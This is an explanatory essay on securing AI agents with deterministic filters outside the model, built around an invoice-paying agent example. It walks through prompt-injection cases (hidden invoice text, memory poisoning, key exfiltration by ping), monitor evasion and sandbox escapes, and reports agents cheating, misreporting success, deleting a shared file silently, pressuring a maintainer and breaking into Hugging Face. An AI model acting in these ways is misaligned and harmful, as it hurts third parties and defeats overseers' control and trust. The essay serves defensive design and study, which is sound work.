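# Treating an AI model as untrusted: deterministic output filters and the ban on changing their rules at runtime

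## Background: policies, reference monitors and zero trust

In computer security, a component is untrusted if the argument that the system is secure does not assume the component will behave well. Operating systems treat ordinary programs this way, confining each one to its own memory and files however well or badly it is written. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing line of work that gives the same treatment to AI models that can act on the world. One such design puts a small, fixed program outside the model to check every output that could have an effect. This program is a deterministic filter, so it makes the same decision whenever the request, the rules and the recorded facts are the same. The person or organisation that deploys the system, called the operator, sets the rules in advance, and in the strict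 form of the design nothing in the running system can change them.

Most of the ideas behind this design are decades older than language models. They come from engineers who had to let people with different access rights share one mainframe.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as an email search, and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for mentions of an event in recent emails, with a summary saved to a file. That request can lead to a search, several retrievals and a write to storage. Each call is only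 a proposed action until the software runs it, and a filter checks the call before that happens.

A company might use such an agent to process its supplier invoices. This accounts-payable agent has four tools, which let it read invoices, look up suppliers in the company's register, make payments and send email. Suppose a PDF invoice arrives with a line of white text on a white background, which says that the supplier has changed banks and that all open invoices should be paid to a new account. A clerk would not see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the invoice and may act on it.

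This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a CV containing hidden instructions for a recruiting system to approve the candidate for interview. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of injected text in an input from a successful attack, which occurs only when the model follows that text in place of the user's task. Even then, the company's money moves only if the software runs the payment.

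The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's invoice all become one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), which the same layers of the model process. The company can put markers around the invoice and tell the model to treat it as data, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

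Databases once had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and the database runs it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts that parameterised queries solved the problem, rather than better recognition of malicious queries. The programmer fixes the structure of the command first, and the database then inserts the user's input as a value that it cannot parse as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data, which natural language lacks. Models also learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

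Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same contrast in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for an attacker who lacks them. The Centre advises reducing the likelihood and damage of such tricks instead of hoping for a fix, and reconsidering the use of a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

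*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. Training may still make attacks rarer, and the proof does not cover models built with an enforced separation.

Even with a good separator, agents would still need to take some instructions from what they read. A tool's documentation, for example, has to change how an agent behaves. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that is summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, finds that the issue depends on another one, and decides to summarise both, which would probably please the user. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Invoices make the distinction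 harder still. A good agent follows the instruction "Please quote reference 4471 with your payment", but "Please pay into our new account" could be an attack, even though it is the same sort of sentence and perhaps from the same author.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* concludes that something outside the model has to enforce the separation, because nothing can enforce it inside the model. Injection is only one reason to distrust a model, since the model can also propose a harmful action without an attacker.

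### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and to write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's findings on the problem. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines do nothing against such a person. The panel thought commercial operating systems did little better, because their designers had planned only for accidents.

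The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the working mechanism:

- It must be tamper proof. If an attacker can alter the monitor, its checks are worth nothing.
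- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check has to be as trustworthy as the monitor.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The panel required the reference monitor to be small because it had a low opinion of attack exercises. Teams of friendly attackers had so far broken into every system they tried, but Anderson pointed out that a team's failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The alternative is complete analysis, which is feasible only for something small.

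Anderson's criticism of one real system shows how the requirements work together. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register, a simple kind of reference monitor, kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several attack exercises had already succeeded against it.

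*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the concept to AI agents. It places the monitor at the agent's action boundary, the set of interfaces through which the agent reaches files, commands, the network and stored data. The monitor may consist of several checkpoints, as long as together they catch every security-relevant action before it happens. For example, checking every use of a payment tool does little good if the agent can also reach the bank's website from a command line.

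The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Calling these parts "trusted" means that their failure can do damage, not that they are reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places an agent's host operating system, isolation mechanisms, monitor and policy in this base, and leaves the model and most tools outside. The policy belongs there because even a flawless monitor will enforce a mistaken rule. In the invoice system, the supplier register belongs there too, because a forged entry would lead the monitor to approve a payment to a thief. Anderson's concept also relied on many assumptions, including reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

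In one attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, a malicious document or website could plant instructions in "Memories", a feature that stores a user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this partly as a failure of tamper resistance, because the app treated its memory as a trusted source but let third-party text into it.

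Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The principle of least privilege says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an error or a break-in. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for caution when a system saves time by remembering earlier approvals, because the system must update them whenever permissions change.

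Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once fell short on least privilege. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address then sent the keys to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that the agent may not have needed every shell command, with unrestricted arguments, at all times.

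A further principle, fail-safe defaults, is the origin of default deny, the practice of refusing whatever no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. They argued that an error in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which someone soon complains about, while an error in a rule that forbids something tends to let it through, perhaps unnoticed. They said, though, that all eight principles were warnings rather than absolute rules.

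### Zero trust and the three policy roles

Organisations long protected their networks with a firewall at the edge, and a user or machine inside could reach a great deal. An attacker who gets past the edge can therefore move about freely, as Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, users and machines are not trusted just because they are inside the network. NIST defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network treated as already compromised.

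NIST compares a zone of assumed trust to the area near airport gates, where everyone has passed one security checkpoint and counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. For an agent, the zone can shrink to a single tool call, so a valid login in the morning is not enough to authorize a payment in the afternoon. Zero trust is now used in practice, and NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build zero trust architectures from commercially available technology.

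The name overstates the case a little, since some part of the system still has to decide, and everyone depends on it. NIST and the wider practice of access control divide the work into roles:

| Role | Usual name | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Policy decision point | Compares a request with the policy and answers yes or no |
| Enforcing | Policy enforcement point | Stands in the path of the request and lets it through or stops it |
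| Administering | Policy administration point | Creates the policy and changes it |

The name for the administering role comes from OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access rules. NIST's term "policy administrator" can mislead, because that component opens and closes connections according to the decisions of a separate component, the policy engine, and writes no policy. The OASIS standard also names a policy information point, which supplies facts a decision needs, such as the account number on record for a supplier.

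Deciding and enforcing can share one program without much harm. Administering the rules needs more care, because a component that can both request actions and rewrite the rules can approve its own requests. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. Answering that means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara may change who may change that list, and so on.

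Rose and colleagues warn that a person with access to the policy engine's rules can make an unapproved change or a mistake, so they want every change logged and open to audit. They also warn that an attacker might trick a software agent that helps run security systems into granting the attacker more access. Their architecture logically separates the traffic that configures the system from the traffic that carries the organisation's work, though they also want policies that respond to changing conditions.

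### The accounts-payable policy

The operator of the accounts-payable agent lets it use its four tools subject to five rules:

1. Pay only the account on record for a registered supplier.
2. Pay at most €5,000 in one payment.
3. Pay at most €20,000 in one day.
4. Send no email outside the company once the agent has read a bank file.
5. Deny whatever no rule allows.

A bank file here is a statement or payment file from the company's own bank. These files can end up in the same folder as the invoices, where the agent's reading tool can open them.

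Suppose the model follows the white text in the invoice and proposes a payment of €3,200 to the new account. The monitor looks up the supplier, finds a different account number and refuses the payment under Rule 1, so no money moves. The same €3,200 to the account on record would go through if the day's total stayed within €20,000. A genuine invoice for €7,000 would fail under Rule 2, and someone at the company would have to pay it by hand. If the agent tried to add a new supplier to the register, Rule 5 would stop it, because no rule allows that action.

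Some of these decisions depend on more than the request. For Rule 1 the monitor needs the register, for Rule 3 a running total of the day's payments, and for Rule 4 a record of whether the agent has opened a bank file. The rules also do not stop every loss. An injected instruction could still make the agent pay a registered supplier up to €20,000 a day that the company does not owe.

Sometimes a supplier does change banks. Rule 1 then blocks every payment to the new account until someone updates the register. The agent may have the supplier's genuine letter with the correct number, but it has no tool for updating the register. If it had one, instructions in white text on the next invoice could lead it to enter a fraudulent account.

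## What it means to treat a model as untrusted

Treating a model as untrusted means relying on limits that hold whatever the model proposes. An engineer defending the accounts-payable agent to the company's auditor could say that no payment can reach an account outside the supplier register. An engineer who instead says that the model almost always ignores instructions hidden in invoices is still trusting the model.

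The second engineer's kind of claim is that the policy allows every effect the system can have, whatever sequence of outputs the model produces. The claim would still hold if the company replaced the model with a random text generator or let the thief type the tool calls, although few suppliers would then be paid. The company could also install next year's model without a new security argument, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the argument should hold across models. On that paper's definition, a prohibited action that the monitor blocks before it runs is not a security violation, so a system can be secure even if its model often proposes thefts.

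### Untrusted, unreliable and malicious

Calling a model untrusted makes no claim about the model itself, though people often take the word to mean malicious, unreliable or misaligned. A malicious model is one that someone has built or altered to do harm, perhaps with a backdoor hidden in its parameters. An unreliable model makes mistakes, such as reading a smudged 3 as an 8. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, such as emptying the invoice queue by any means. These three descriptions are claims about the model that evidence could refute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly neither assumes nor excludes misalignment and backdoors.

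A part is trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it to work, and a trusted part need not be trustworthy. If forty clerks can edit the supplier register with a shared password, the register is still trusted but not trustworthy, and no filter will fix that. An untrusted model may be perfectly trustworthy, in which case the company gets fewer refused payments and less wasted work, but its security still doesn't depend on the model.

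### Where the line runs

The adversary in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* controls or influences some of what the agent reads, such as web pages, documents, code repositories and tool output. It needs no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads from outside can widen the agent's permissions. All the attacks the paper analyses come from outsiders, but its requirements apply equally when a harmful proposal comes from the model's own error or misaligned aims.

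Most tools stay outside the trusted base, but any part of a tool that enforcement depends on belongs inside it. For example, if the payment tool could change the account number after the filter had checked it, the check would be worthless, so the trusted base must include the code that sends the approved number to the bank.

The paper also treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted parts. A filter has to read what the model writes, so every tool call is potentially hostile input. The amount field might contain a paragraph of text, or the supplier's name might be a million characters long. If that crashes the filter, and the software around it treats a crash as permission, the model has bypassed the policy without breaking any of its rules. Operating systems have the same problem because any program can make any request of the kernel, the privileged core of the system, and the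 kernel has to handle every request safely.

Programs that only display a model's output face this danger too. In an attack called Terminal DiLLMa, injected text led a model to print control codes, which the user's terminal then executed.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent to an operating system in detail, with the language model as the untrusted user and the software that runs the agent as the kernel. The paper also examines four widely used open-source agents. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code also controls the permission check. The agents also kept security guidance in text files that the model reads, and later text can override that guidance.

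### Judges, parsers, code writers and approvers

Some parts of a real design are hard to classify as trusted or untrusted. A simple test is to imagine the part producing its worst possible output and check whether a forbidden effect could follow. If it could, the part is trusted, even if the designers call it untrusted.

A company might add a second model to judge whether each proposed payment looks like fraud. If this judge can release a payment that the rules would refuse, the company loses money when the judge is fooled, so the judge is part of the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to that arrangement because nobody can write down which actions the judge will allow under which histories, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy. The company can instead require both the rules and the judge to approve each payment. The worst the judge can then do is approve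 everything, which leaves the five rules as strong as before, or refuse everything, which stops the work. The judge is still a useful extra check, but the security claim doesn't depend on it.

A model that prepares facts for the filter is easier to overlook. Rule 4, the ban on outside email once the agent has read a bank file, works only if something decides which files are bank files. An engineer might have a small model read and label each file in the invoice folder. One wrong label can then let a bank statement leave the company, so the labelling model is trusted, even though the rule is still a few lines of ordinary code and the filter still gives the same answer for the same recorded facts. The engineer could avoid trusting the model by having the bank deliver its files through a separate channel, or by treating every unidentified file as a bank file and accepting that more emails will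 be blocked.

Whether a company is trusting the model when it uses filter code the model wrote depends on how people checked the code. If a proof checker confirms that the code meets a precise specification, the company can rely on the code even if the model was hostile. It is then trusting the proof checker, the specification and the tools that turn the code into a running program. If a programmer only skimmed the code and ran a few examples, the company is still trusting the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the validation of checks written by models an open challenge.

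If the company adds a button that lets a manager release invoices above €5,000, the manager can permit what the rules refuse and so becomes part of the trusted base, even when tired. The paper lists human operators as a separate weak link, because users approve prompts they do not understand and administrators write rules that are too permissive. People also turn the prompts off. In one attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, a malicious support ticket led the agent to leak secrets from a developer's machine, but only if the developer had disabled the approval step or chosen a mode that minimises it.

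If the model writes the summary above the button ("Routine payment to a known supplier"), it can also mislead the manager into approving a payment they would otherwise reject. The screen therefore has to show the account number and the amount taken from the request itself.

### The argument for distrust

Building a system this way takes effort and blocks some legitimate work, so the stance needs an argument. It rests on three premises:

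1. No test shows that a model obeys on every input.
2. Some actions are too costly to stake on the model's obedience.
3. Engineers can show that a small mechanism outside the model is correct.

If all three hold, the small mechanism should determine whether high-stakes actions go ahead. The argument doesn't cover low-stakes actions, and an agent that only sorts invoices into folders may not need such a mechanism.

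### No test covers every input

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different 100-token texts, so testers can only try a sample. If a model passes all 10,000 independent random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its average failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.03%, but an attacker has no reason to stick to such inputs.

Evaluations in which the attacker studies the defence first support this. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, covers adaptive attacks that get past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites it for the claim that attackers keep succeeding with little extra effort, and adds that defences for image-recognition models were also defeated a generation earlier. In a public contest in November 2026,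 recorded in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant model and 11.4% on the least resistant. A rate of 0.3% is low, but a persistent attacker can make thousands of attempts.

Models also break rules when nobody attacks them. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete a task. In its results from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's rate was the lowest of any model and that the highest was 62.8%. In one case an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

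Even at the best figure, a 0.8% chance of cheating per run, the chance of at least one case in 500 independent runs is 1 − 0.992^500, or about 98%. The expected number of cases is four.

That sum needs two cautions. First, the 0.8% is not an everyday rate. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but its researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to measure cheating, so each one presumably offers a chance to cheat, which a normal morning of processing invoices may not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to an everyday figure because it studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of them contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success.

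The other weak point is the assumption that cases are independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. When cheating spreads like this, cases cluster. At the same average rate, a batch of 500 is more likely to contain no cheating, but a batch that does contain some tends to have many more cases. Exposure to cheating can also raise the average rate.

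A model is harder to test when it can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audits give more direct evidence. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal state connected test awareness to a choice the model made. But the company gave little indication of the effect's size or even its direction, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Until someone measures the effect, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in an office.

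A model can also wrongly conclude that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. An agent that mistakes ordinary work for a test could do real damage despite a clean record.

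### Are better models and detectors enough?

Many people in the industry would accept most of this and still put their effort into improving the model. OpenAI calls model alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour, and it has made progress. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for higher-severity misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model misbehaves in 0.8% of runs and a detector catches 95% of those cases, misbehaviour goes undetected in only 0.04% of runs. Human clerks probably do no better, and companies employ them without demanding proof that they will behave.

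This is a good argument, and it may well be right for much office work. But the multiplication assumes that the detector misses cases at random, and under attack its misses won't be random. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks tuned separately against a model and against its guard were combined to defeat both. A model that can work out what a detector looks for creates a similar problem even without an attacker.

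UK AISI researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, under a monitor that had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Detectors therefore remain useful, particularly against elaborate misbehaviour, but the trend is unfavourable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

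The comparison with a clerk is apt because companies restrict even honest clerks, most of whom cannot release a large payment alone. Clerks also work at human speed and can lose their jobs, while an attacker who finds an invoice that fools one copy of a model can send it to every company that uses the same model.

The approaches can be combined, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports using both. A better model proposes fewer bad payments. The disagreement is over whether there should be an independent safeguard against the ones it still proposes.

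### Which actions are too costly

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, which is what treating a model as untrusted means.

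Reports from ordinary users are more numerous but much less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated the harm as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121 of them, and as negligible or minor in about four in five. Nobody has verified the incidents, and a collection of complaints can't show how often agents misbehave, but the ratings do suggest that a business can tolerate most misbehaviour.

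An economist might therefore reject the second premise, since businesses routinely take risks and price them. If one run in 10,000 sends €3,200 to a thief, the average loss is €0.32 a run. That is less than the cost of a clerk's time to check the payment, and insurance might cover it. A filter also has costs, including the time someone must now spend paying the genuine €7,000 invoice by hand.

The economist's calculation is sound if its two inputs are. But the rate of one in 10,000 came from normal traffic, and it stops applying once an attacker finds a sentence that works. The €3,200 figure also depends on a limit that the filter itself provides, because without Rules 2 and 3 the agent could pay out the whole balance. Some losses can't sensibly be priced. For example, the company cannot get back a bank statement that has gone to a stranger. The premise holds for actions whose worst case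 is very large or irreversible. For other actions, the economist has a point, and an operator who puts a strict filter in front of everything is probably wasting money.

### Why a small mechanism is different

Testing cannot cover every input to a filter either, since a payment request can contain any text. But a small program sorts its inputs into a few cases, and an engineer can reason about every input in a case at once. For Rule 2, the amount is either not a number, a number above 5,000, or a number of 5,000 or less. The filter refuses the first two cases. The third includes negative numbers. A payment of minus €4,000 would satisfy the €5,000 limit, lower the day's running total and make room for more payments under Rule 3, so the check must also refuse any amount that is not above zero. With that repair, the engineer has covered every possible amount, including those nobody thought to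 test. No one can do the same for a language model with billions of parameters and no precise specification of what it should do.

Critics reply that the filter is only a small part of the trusted base. That base also includes an operating system, isolation software and network services, together millions of lines of code, and they argue that a capable enough model will find a flaw in them. They can point to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some model safeguards disabled. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let the agents fetch software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to communicate between runs and send requests to outside systems. They compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access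 to an OpenAI research cluster without direction from an outside attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that this containment never met the old requirements. The package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, so no monitor checked every path. It also held shared data that the agents could write to, so supposedly isolated runs could communicate. On this view, the incident resulted from a badly built boundary and is not evidence against using one.

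That seems right as an account of this incident, but the paper acknowledges that sound containment is difficult to build and validate, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and almost every real deployment depends on some. The third premise is therefore strong for the filter and weaker for everything below it. It is also stronger for the accounts-payable agent than for a programming agent. The accounts-payable agent has four narrow tools and cannot run commands, so the paths are few enough to list. A programming agent with a command line and a package service has far more.

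Even a perfect mechanism doesn't change the model itself. The accounts-payable agent will still misread smudged figures, and it can tell the manager that it has reconciled the accounts when it hasn't, because no rule covers what it says in a report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats hallucination, sycophancy and deception within models as out of scope.

Correct enforcement also doesn't show that the policy matches what people want, which the paper describes as an open research problem. The company probably set its €5,000 limit so that a person would review every large invoice. But if an agent pays a €7,000 invoice in two instalments of €3,500, both to the account on record, it breaks none of the five rules and no one reviews the invoice.

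## What a deterministic filter is and which rules it can enforce

In mathematical terms, a deterministic filter is a function, which one can write as

f(r, v, s) ∈ {allow, deny, escalate}

with these inputs:

- r is the canonical request, which is the proposed action after other code has rewritten it into one standard form, so that "3200" and "€3,200.00" become the same amount.
- v is the policy version, such as the five accounts-payable rules as they stood on 1 March.
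- s is the recorded state, which holds every other fact the rules use, such as the supplier register, the day's running total and whether the agent has opened a bank file.

"Escalate" sends the request to a person. The person's answer goes into the recorded state and the filter runs again, so an auditor can later reconstruct even a decision that involved human judgement.

Because the state is an input, the filter can answer the same request differently at different times, as it does under Rule 3 once the day's total nears €20,000. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a filter for agents that run shell commands, and its main example works the same way. An agent uploads a report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second because its record of the report has changed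 from public to sensitive.

The recorded state sums up what the agent has done so far. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) base their account of agent policies on that history, which they call the execution path. It is the sequence of model calls, tool calls and delegations in one task. Each policy is a deterministic function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and a state shared by all the organisation's agents. One example rule blocks access to personal data unless a checking step appears earlier in the path. Another, which keeps a bank's advisory and trading sides apart, needs the shared state because one agent may read the confidential files and a different agent may do the trading.

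Ordinary access control is a special case in this framework that ignores the path and considers only which agent is requesting which type of action. An instruction in the prompt does not count as a policy because it makes some paths less likely without blocking any. For most rules, the filter can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, instead of the full path.

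### What replay is good for

An auditor who has the recorded request, policy version and state can rerun the filter and must get the original decision. Kaptein and colleagues insist on determinism because nobody could verify a log of decisions that might have come out differently. The log has to record the state at the time of each decision. For example, rerunning the filter on today's supplier register will not reproduce a decision from March if the supplier has changed banks since.

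Engineers can also keep a file of past requests with the correct decisions and test every new version of the filter against it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into rules for tool calls, replays existing transcripts and checks its rules without a model.

Replaying an old transcript through a new version of the filter can't show what the agent would have done after a new refusal. If the new version denies the tenth request, the eleventh is no longer good evidence, because the agent would have read the refusal and might have tried something else. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran 389 tasks with and without a filter. The filter prevented 29 attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was in place. That filter was a model acting as a judge, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but a refusal from a fixed rule can also change what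 an agent does next.

A deterministic filter can still enforce an incorrect or incomplete policy. If someone types €50,000 instead of €5,000 into Rule 2, every replay will apply the same wrong limit.

### Is there a boundary to probe?

Some vendors make stronger claims for determinism. AgenticRail's *Deterministic AI Enforcement*, a page promoting the company's product, argues that attackers can find and exploit a classifier's boundaries, whereas a fixed rule has "No boundary to probe — rule either applies or it does not".

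That is wrong, because the decision table on the same page has a boundary at 300 seconds and refuses any request whose timestamp is off by more than that. Rule 2 has a boundary at €5,000. An attacker with a copy of the filter who knew only that the limit lay between €0 and €10,000 could find it to the euro in 14 tries by halving the range each time. Rule 3 has a boundary at midnight, so the agent can pay out €20,000 at 23:59 and another €20,000 at 00:01 without breaking the rule.

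An attacker gains little from knowing the policy if it blocks every action it should. Sistla and colleagues sensibly assume that the attacker knows the entire policy. The danger is a gap, an action that the policy should block but doesn't. Once someone finds a gap in a fixed rule, it works every time, at every company with the same rule, until somebody changes the rule.

Adding randomness would be a poor way to fix a filter's weaknesses, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack has a 30% chance of getting past an unpredictable filter on each try, and the tries are independent, ten tries give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With a deterministic filter, an engineer can at least reproduce the attack and confirm that a repair stops it.

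AgenticRail illustrates the trouble with classifiers using a credit decision that scores 0.73 on Tuesday and 0.68 on Wednesday, against a threshold of 0.70. The context was slightly different on Wednesday, so even a deterministic classifier could have produced both scores. The difficulty is that nobody could have predicted which differences in context would matter.

### Deterministic but hard to analyse

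A filter is analysable if an engineer can reason about whole classes of inputs at once, as with the amounts in Rule 2, but not every deterministic filter is analysable.

A regular expression, a text pattern such as "two letters followed by twenty digits", usually has both qualities. An algorithm can decide whether two such patterns accept exactly the same texts, though it may be very slow. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) show in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that an algorithm can also decide whether a monitor could enforce a policy, provided a finite automaton, which has the same power as a regular expression, can describe that policy. No algorithm can decide this in every case for policies that need a stack, such as one requiring a system to undo its steps in reverse order after a failure. A pattern also covers only characters, so an email that spells out an account number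 in words would pass.

Ordinary counters can also make policies impossible to analyze in general. Ray considers a rule language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Each decision is quick and deterministic, yet no algorithm can tell, for every policy in that language, whether the policy ever refuses anything. Analysis is possible in a restricted language whose counters only go up and whose rules compare each counter with a fixed number. Rule 3 fits this restricted language if payments only add to the total. If refunds lowered the total, the rule would no longer fit, and analysis would no longer be guaranteed to work.

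A neural classifier with frozen weights gives the same score each time if the arithmetic is the same, but Hong, She and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that nobody can reason formally about how such guardrails behave. Ray showed why this matters by inserting a 16-token claim of administrator approval into the text that model judges scored, and changing nothing else. With the threshold fixed, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

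A language model used as a judge may not even be deterministic. Operators often set its temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step and should remove the randomness. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges at this setting on ten scenarios, three times each. One of them, Kimi K2.6, blocked the agent in 3 of its 30 trials, each time in a different scenario, so its verdicts were inconsistent in three of the ten scenarios. The model was reached through a service that can route requests to different providers, which may explain the variation. An operator who kept the hardware and software the same might get repeatable answers, but nobody could analyse the judge even then.

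Formal rules can also depend on a model that reads text, like the one that might label bank files for Rule 4. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has a decision procedure with a machine-checked proof, but the proof doesn't cover the step that turns a free-form conversation into a record that the customer consented. If that step records a consent the customer never gave, the procedure will allow the wrong action even though it applies its rules correctly.

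A rule that reads a clock or a remote list is deterministic only if the reading goes into the recorded state. Logging the time, or a dated copy of the list, makes it possible to replay the rule's decision. Kaptein and colleagues list a rule that limits agents to certain hours as depending on the agent's identity alone, though it also depends on the time. They also count it among the rules that the system can check once, before a task begins, so a task that starts a minute before the permitted hours end could go on making payments all evening.

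### Schneider's theorem

There are some rules that no filter of this kind can enforce, however well it is built. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such an execution monitor has access only to one run up to the present moment, and has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

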